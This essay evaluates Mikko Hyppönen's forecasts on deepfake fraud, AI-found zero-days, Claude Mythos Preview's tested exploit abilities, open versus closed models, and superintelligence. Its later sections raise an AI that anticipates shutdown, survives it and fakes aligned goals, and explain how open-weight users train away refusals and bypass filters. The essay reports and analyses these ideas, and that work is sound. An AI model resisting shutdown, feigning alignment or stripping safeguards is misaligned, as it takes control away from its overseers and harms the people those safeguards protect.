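The largest single fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 was again a deepfake. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that scammers impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets. That was 2.6% of the HK$5.64 billion lost in 32,142 fraud cases. Fraud losses fell by 11.3% in 2025 as a whole, according to ADCC's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. A government paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) states that police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026, while 11,565 technology crimes cost victims HK$2.07 billion.

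These counts include only cases that victims reported and police recognised as deepfakes. A Columbia University researcher told Columbia Magazine that reliable public statistics on such attacks don't exist, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to come forward. The researcher also expected criminals to use the technology first in high-value attacks that justify the effort, which fits the Hong Kong cases well. Hyppönen was right that deepfakes would become a serious tool for fraud, but the Hong Kong figures don't show the rapid growth in cases he predicted.

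### Safe words

To guard against deepfakes, Hyppönen recommends that relatives or colleagues agree on a safe word. If someone on a call asks for money or a confidential document, the other person asks for the word before complying. He admitted to The Next Web that this sounded "a little bit ridiculous" but called it very cheap insurance.

A safe word works because software can copy a face and voice from recordings, but the recordings don't contain a word that the family or team has kept private. This check remains useful however realistic deepfakes become, whereas looking for visual flaws becomes less reliable as they improve. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* also recommends a safe word.

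A safe word fails if a criminal learns it, which can happen through a hacked company email account or on a call where someone says it. People must also remember to ask for it, which is hard when a relative seems to be in danger or a manager wants an urgent payment. The finance worker in Hong Kong would have had to challenge an apparent superior in front of several apparent colleagues. A company can make this easier by requiring the check for every large transfer, so that asking doesn't imply distrust.

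A shared word also doesn't help against strangers, who have none to give. It therefore can't expose the MrBeast offer, the romance fraudster, the flat that doesn't exist, or most other deep scams. In the FBI's figures, the AI-related crimes that most clearly involve posing as a colleague or relative are business email compromise, with losses of $30 million, and calls that imitate a loved one in distress, with losses of just over $5 million. Together they make up about 4% of AI-related losses. Investment fraud, in which the victim has often never met the person asking for money, makes up 71%.

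## AI that finds software flaws, open models and superintelligence

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. In January 2024 Hyppönen told The Next Web that AI would probably soon be able to find zero-days, though it was "not exactly there yet". He thought this would be great when owners searched their own code and awful when attackers searched it.

Attackers and software owners both start by having the model look for a place where unexpected input makes a program do something its author didn't intend, then test whether the flaw is real. The owner uses the result to write a fix, while the attacker uses it to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Owners also want working exploits as proof that a flaw is real, so a request for one doesn't show whether the user is an attacker.

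A program's owner can search its source code for flaws before release, while an outsider often has only the binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. At the Sphere conference, Hyppönen said he expected the owner's advantage to shrink. He said LLMs had read all the code on GitHub and the next step was to give one a binary and have it find the bugs and write the exploits. SC Media UK quoted him as saying, "Then you have unlimited zero days."

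Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the owner fixes 90, and an attacker's independent search finds half of the original 100. On average, five of the flaws the attacker finds will still be unfixed. But if both sides use the same model and it finds the same 90 flaws each time, the attacker has none to use, provided the owner searched first and customers installed the fixes.

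In a thesis, a student working at WithSecure had already demonstrated part of the danger by fully automating the search for vulnerabilities that would give an ordinary Windows 11 user administrator rights. An administrator can do things an ordinary user can't, such as switching off security software. WithSecure classified the thesis. "It was too good," Hyppönen said. He didn't say whether the flaws were new to Microsoft or whether an LLM did the searching, so the thesis is better evidence for automated attacks than for AI that finds zero-days.

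### "Losing count"

The part of the prediction about defenders came true within the year. In November 2024 Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, reported that its AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw. In June 2025 researchers at UC Berkeley reported that AI models had found 15 zero-days in 188 open-source code bases. IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025) cites both cases alongside Hyppönen's opening speech at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2025. He said he was "already losing count" of the zero-days LLMs had discovered, and called AI "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers".

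The claim was part of a wider argument that security had never been better. Gonzales (2025) reported in *Black Hat 2025* that Hyppönen pointed to locked-down devices such as the iPhone and the Xbox, which are so hard to break into that attackers go after their users instead. In *From Viruses to Cyberwar*, a 2026 podcast episode, he gave Eddy Willems another reason for optimism, which was that attackers find it much harder to evade anomaly detection than the detection of known malware.

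Ian Paterson, who runs the security company Plurilock, told IT Brew that attackers "definitely have an edge" because no compliance department slows them down. Hyppönen's count of discoveries doesn't settle the disagreement, because researchers publish the zero-days they find, while criminals keep theirs secret for as long as they can. A public count will therefore show defenders ahead even if the two sides are level.

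### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The model also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

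Anthropic's Mike Krieger said the company was "explicitly not releasing" Mythos, according to TechCentral.ie's *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defenses* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix their software first. Sven Herpig of the think tank interface said defenders had the advantage "because they're the only ones with access", and that attackers might gain it once the model became public (interface's *Claude Mythos' impact on Cybersecurity*). Hyppönen doesn't discuss Mythos in his conversation with Willems.

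In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie questioned how much Anthropic had shown, pointing out that it hadn't disclosed how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models, although a flaw is easier to find once somebody has shown where to look. Other sceptics observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

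The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

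The institute also built simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours, The Decoder reports. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6. That later version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before.

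In the AI Security Institute's tests, these networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The tests therefore show that the model can plan and complete a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it, but they don't measure how it would perform against the behaviour detection and automated response that Hyppönen's industry sells.

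### Finding is faster than fixing

Mythos Preview produced far more reports than people could handle. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare used it to find 2,000 vulnerabilities within a month, while Cloudflare's programme of paying outside researchers had led to 359 fixes since 2014. In open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*). By late May, far fewer had reached the projects' maintainers, and few of those had fixes.

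| Flaws found with Mythos Preview | Reported to the makers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Open-source projects, high or critical severity | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Firefox, by April 2026 | 271 | 271 | 100% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May 2026, which Openwall (2026) quoted. Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026)). The gap is partly due to timing, because only 45 days had passed since the model's announcement and the industry's convention, as Anthropic describes it, is to keep a new flaw confidential for 90 days if no fix appears sooner. Staffing also contributes. An article on longform.social quotes Anthropic's report that some maintainers had asked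 the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Ali Ahmed and Rudy Hirschheim of Louisiana State University explained to the university why fixing a software flaw takes longer than finding one. Somebody must confirm that the flaw is real, understand code that may be decades old, and write a change that doesn't break anything else. The software's maker then has to test the change in different environments and coordinate its release. Some weaknesses are design decisions, so removing them means rebuilding part of the system.

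Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed all 271 flaws by the release of Firefox 150, according to Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security*. Microsoft has a large staff, but internal documents reported by Amprazis (2026) in *Το AI Mythos βρήκε τόσο πολλά κενά ασφαλείας στη Microsoft* show that the model found flaws faster than the company's engineers could fix them. A fix protects only the customers who install it, and a system such as exploit_agent can analyze the update to find a way to attack those who haven't.

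Attackers have begun to find zero-days with AI too. Google reported that attackers had used an AI system to identify a new flaw, write a working exploit and prepare a large-scale attack. LSU calls this the first confirmed case. Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant told a London conference that attackers had used AI in early 2026 to find a zero-day in a content collaboration platform, and that Google then helped the vendor fix it (Expert Insights' *AI Has Changed The Speed And Scale Of Cyberattacks*). The part of Hyppönen's prediction about attackers thus took about two years to come true.

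CSIS still considered such cases exceptional in 2026. It also noted that many of Mythos Preview's most powerful exploits combined several flaws, so defenders who block or notice one step can stop the whole attack.

Hyppönen's Black Hat claim reasonably described who was finding flaws in 2025, but it is weaker as a forecast of who will be safer, because defenders gain nothing from a discovery until somebody fixes the flaw. At the same conference a year later, Levi Gundert of Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, said defenders had six to 12 months before they would be "absolutely overwhelmed" (Mastercard). Another speaker, David Weston, argued that faster patching would no longer be enough and that software makers should prevent flaws as they write the code. Forrester reports that this isn't easy either. Yan Shoshitaishvili described rewriting important software libraries in Rust,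 a language that rules out many memory errors, and finding that bugs remained.

### Closed and open models

Hyppönen's main argument for closed models is that their makers can cut off abusers, as OpenAI could with the worms that called its model. The maker of an open-weight model can't, because users run the weights, the numbers that make up the model, on their own machines. The maker can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can train it further until it stops refusing. Their requests also bypass any filters on the maker's servers.

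Hyppönen told heise online in 2024 that many of the language models criminals used were based on Llama, Meta's open model, and that criminals don't care about its licence. He said "I love open source", but he saw no solution to this problem. He wasn't aware of any regulation that treated open and closed models differently, and thought that "maybe we need some".

Hyppönen suggested a hybrid in which users could change most of the system but had to reach its guardrail, the part that blocks harmful requests, through an online service. He wasn't sure it would work. If users have all the weights, they can remove the connection to the guardrail. To prevent this, the maker would have to keep an essential part of the model on its own servers, and users could no longer run the model independently. He also recognised that open-source supporters wouldn't accept a component they couldn't inspect.

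Closed models don't prevent abuse either, as the Mexican break-ins showed. What a company keeps is the ability to act once it notices.

One argument for openness is that a restricted release leaves out defenders who need the model. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to be best at examining widely used software, which resembles its training data, and weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker with expertise in one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there. Defenders with the same expertise would need access to keep up, and Schneier and Lie doubted that the 50 companies given access could replace them. TNO's *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about European access, since Anthropic had shared the model mainly with large American technology companies.

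A company can widen access to its model without publishing the weights, for example by offering the independent audits and funded access for researchers that Schneier and Lie asked for. Unlike such a programme, open weights can't be withdrawn by the maker, and they let users examine confidential code without sending it to another company. Hyppönen told heise online that WithSecure's guidelines forbade him to give AI systems its internal documents or source code. A model running on the company's own machines would avoid much of that problem, but criminals can also run open models without depending on the maker.

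By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, thought such models were only months away. If open models catch up after six months, software owners have six months to fix the flaws the closed model found. Mozilla could use that time well, but a volunteer project that has already asked for fewer flaw reports may not be able to.

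### The second most intelligent being

Hyppönen also expects AI itself to become dangerous. In *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* he imagined an AI that examines its own code and writes a better version, which then writes an even better one. *AI to render humans 'second most intelligent creations'* (Tredger, 2023) quotes his conclusion that people would soon be unable to understand even the basics of how it worked. At Sphere he described the same cycle running a billion times.

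The picture fits ordinary software better than it fits today's models. An LLM's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which come from training, so creating a new version usually takes more than rewriting code. Hyppönen himself told heise online that training was slow and expensive, with a single graphics processor drawing 700 watts around the clock. Each round of improvement would require that time, money and power. An AI that invented more efficient training methods could shorten the rounds, but a billion of them would still be very far off.

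He told The Next Web that humans would become the second most intelligent beings on the planet during his lifetime, though not in 2024. By 2026 he was more cautious, telling Willems that this "might" happen. He has not given a narrower date or a test for deciding when AI has passed humans.

Hyppönen argues in his book that people couldn't simply switch such an AI off, because it could anticipate the attempt and find ways to survive that we can't imagine. The Next Web suggested that Hyppönen's Law might also apply to superintelligent machines. The law was about outsiders breaking into a device, and a superintelligence that criminals could hijack would be a serious problem. But the danger he describes in the book comes from the machine's own aims, which would remain even if nobody could break in.

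Hyppönen said in 2023 that "we cannot control our creations, just like we cannot control our kids." If people can't restrain a more intelligent system, they have to rely on its goals. He therefore wants AI to be aligned, which means that its goals match ours. He told The Next Web that the systems we build must understand humanity and share its long-term interests. He hasn't proposed a way to give an AI such interests or to check that it has them, and a system clever enough to avoid being switched off might also be able to fake them.

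In 2024 Hyppönen told heise online that containing AI systems was important but not a short-term issue, and that he worried more about practical threats, including zero-days. This is compatible with his expecting superintelligence in his lifetime, since he was 54 or 55 and could have meant several decades. Giving containment a lower priority becomes risky if alignment research takes as long as developing the technology. He accepted that developers had to consider containment while building the systems.

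### Would a pause help only adversaries?

At Sphere in 2023, Hyppönen opposed a pause in AI development. According to The Cyber Express, he argued that stopping would give adversaries a chance to advance and exploit the technology. He said OpenAI should lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence), and thought it would be catastrophic if a totalitarian regime built it first. He also expected regulation to catch up, and mentioned the European Union's work on AI rules.

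Hyppönen's argument is strongest against a pause by one country or company, but even then its strength depends on how far behind the rival is. He said at the same event that nobody was as advanced as OpenAI. If a rival is 12 months behind and keeps its usual pace, a six-month pause halves the lead. The argument has become stronger since 2023 because the best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind, so a one-sided pause could soon erase the lead.

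An agreed limit binds adversaries too, provided each side can verify that the others comply. Large training runs are hard to hide. At the 700 watts per processor Hyppönen mentioned, 100,000 processors would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and inspectors could look for data centres of that size. They would have more trouble detecting training methods that need fewer processors, and they couldn't recall open weights that people had already downloaded. Hyppönen said in 2023 that cyber weapons don't deter anyone the way nuclear weapons do, which countries can show off in parades. Software can't be displayed like that because it has no comparable physical presence, which also makes it easy to conceal from inspectors.

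So the case against an agreed limit depends on whether verification can work, which Hyppönen didn't address in his 2023 argument. Trusting OpenAI to build a superintelligence doesn't remove the need for a limit either, because his own warning that we can't control our creations applies to a responsible company as much as to a dictatorship. Schneier and Lie object to Anthropic choosing whose software gets protected first. Their objection applies more strongly to a company building a superintelligence, since the whole world would bear the consequences of its mistake.
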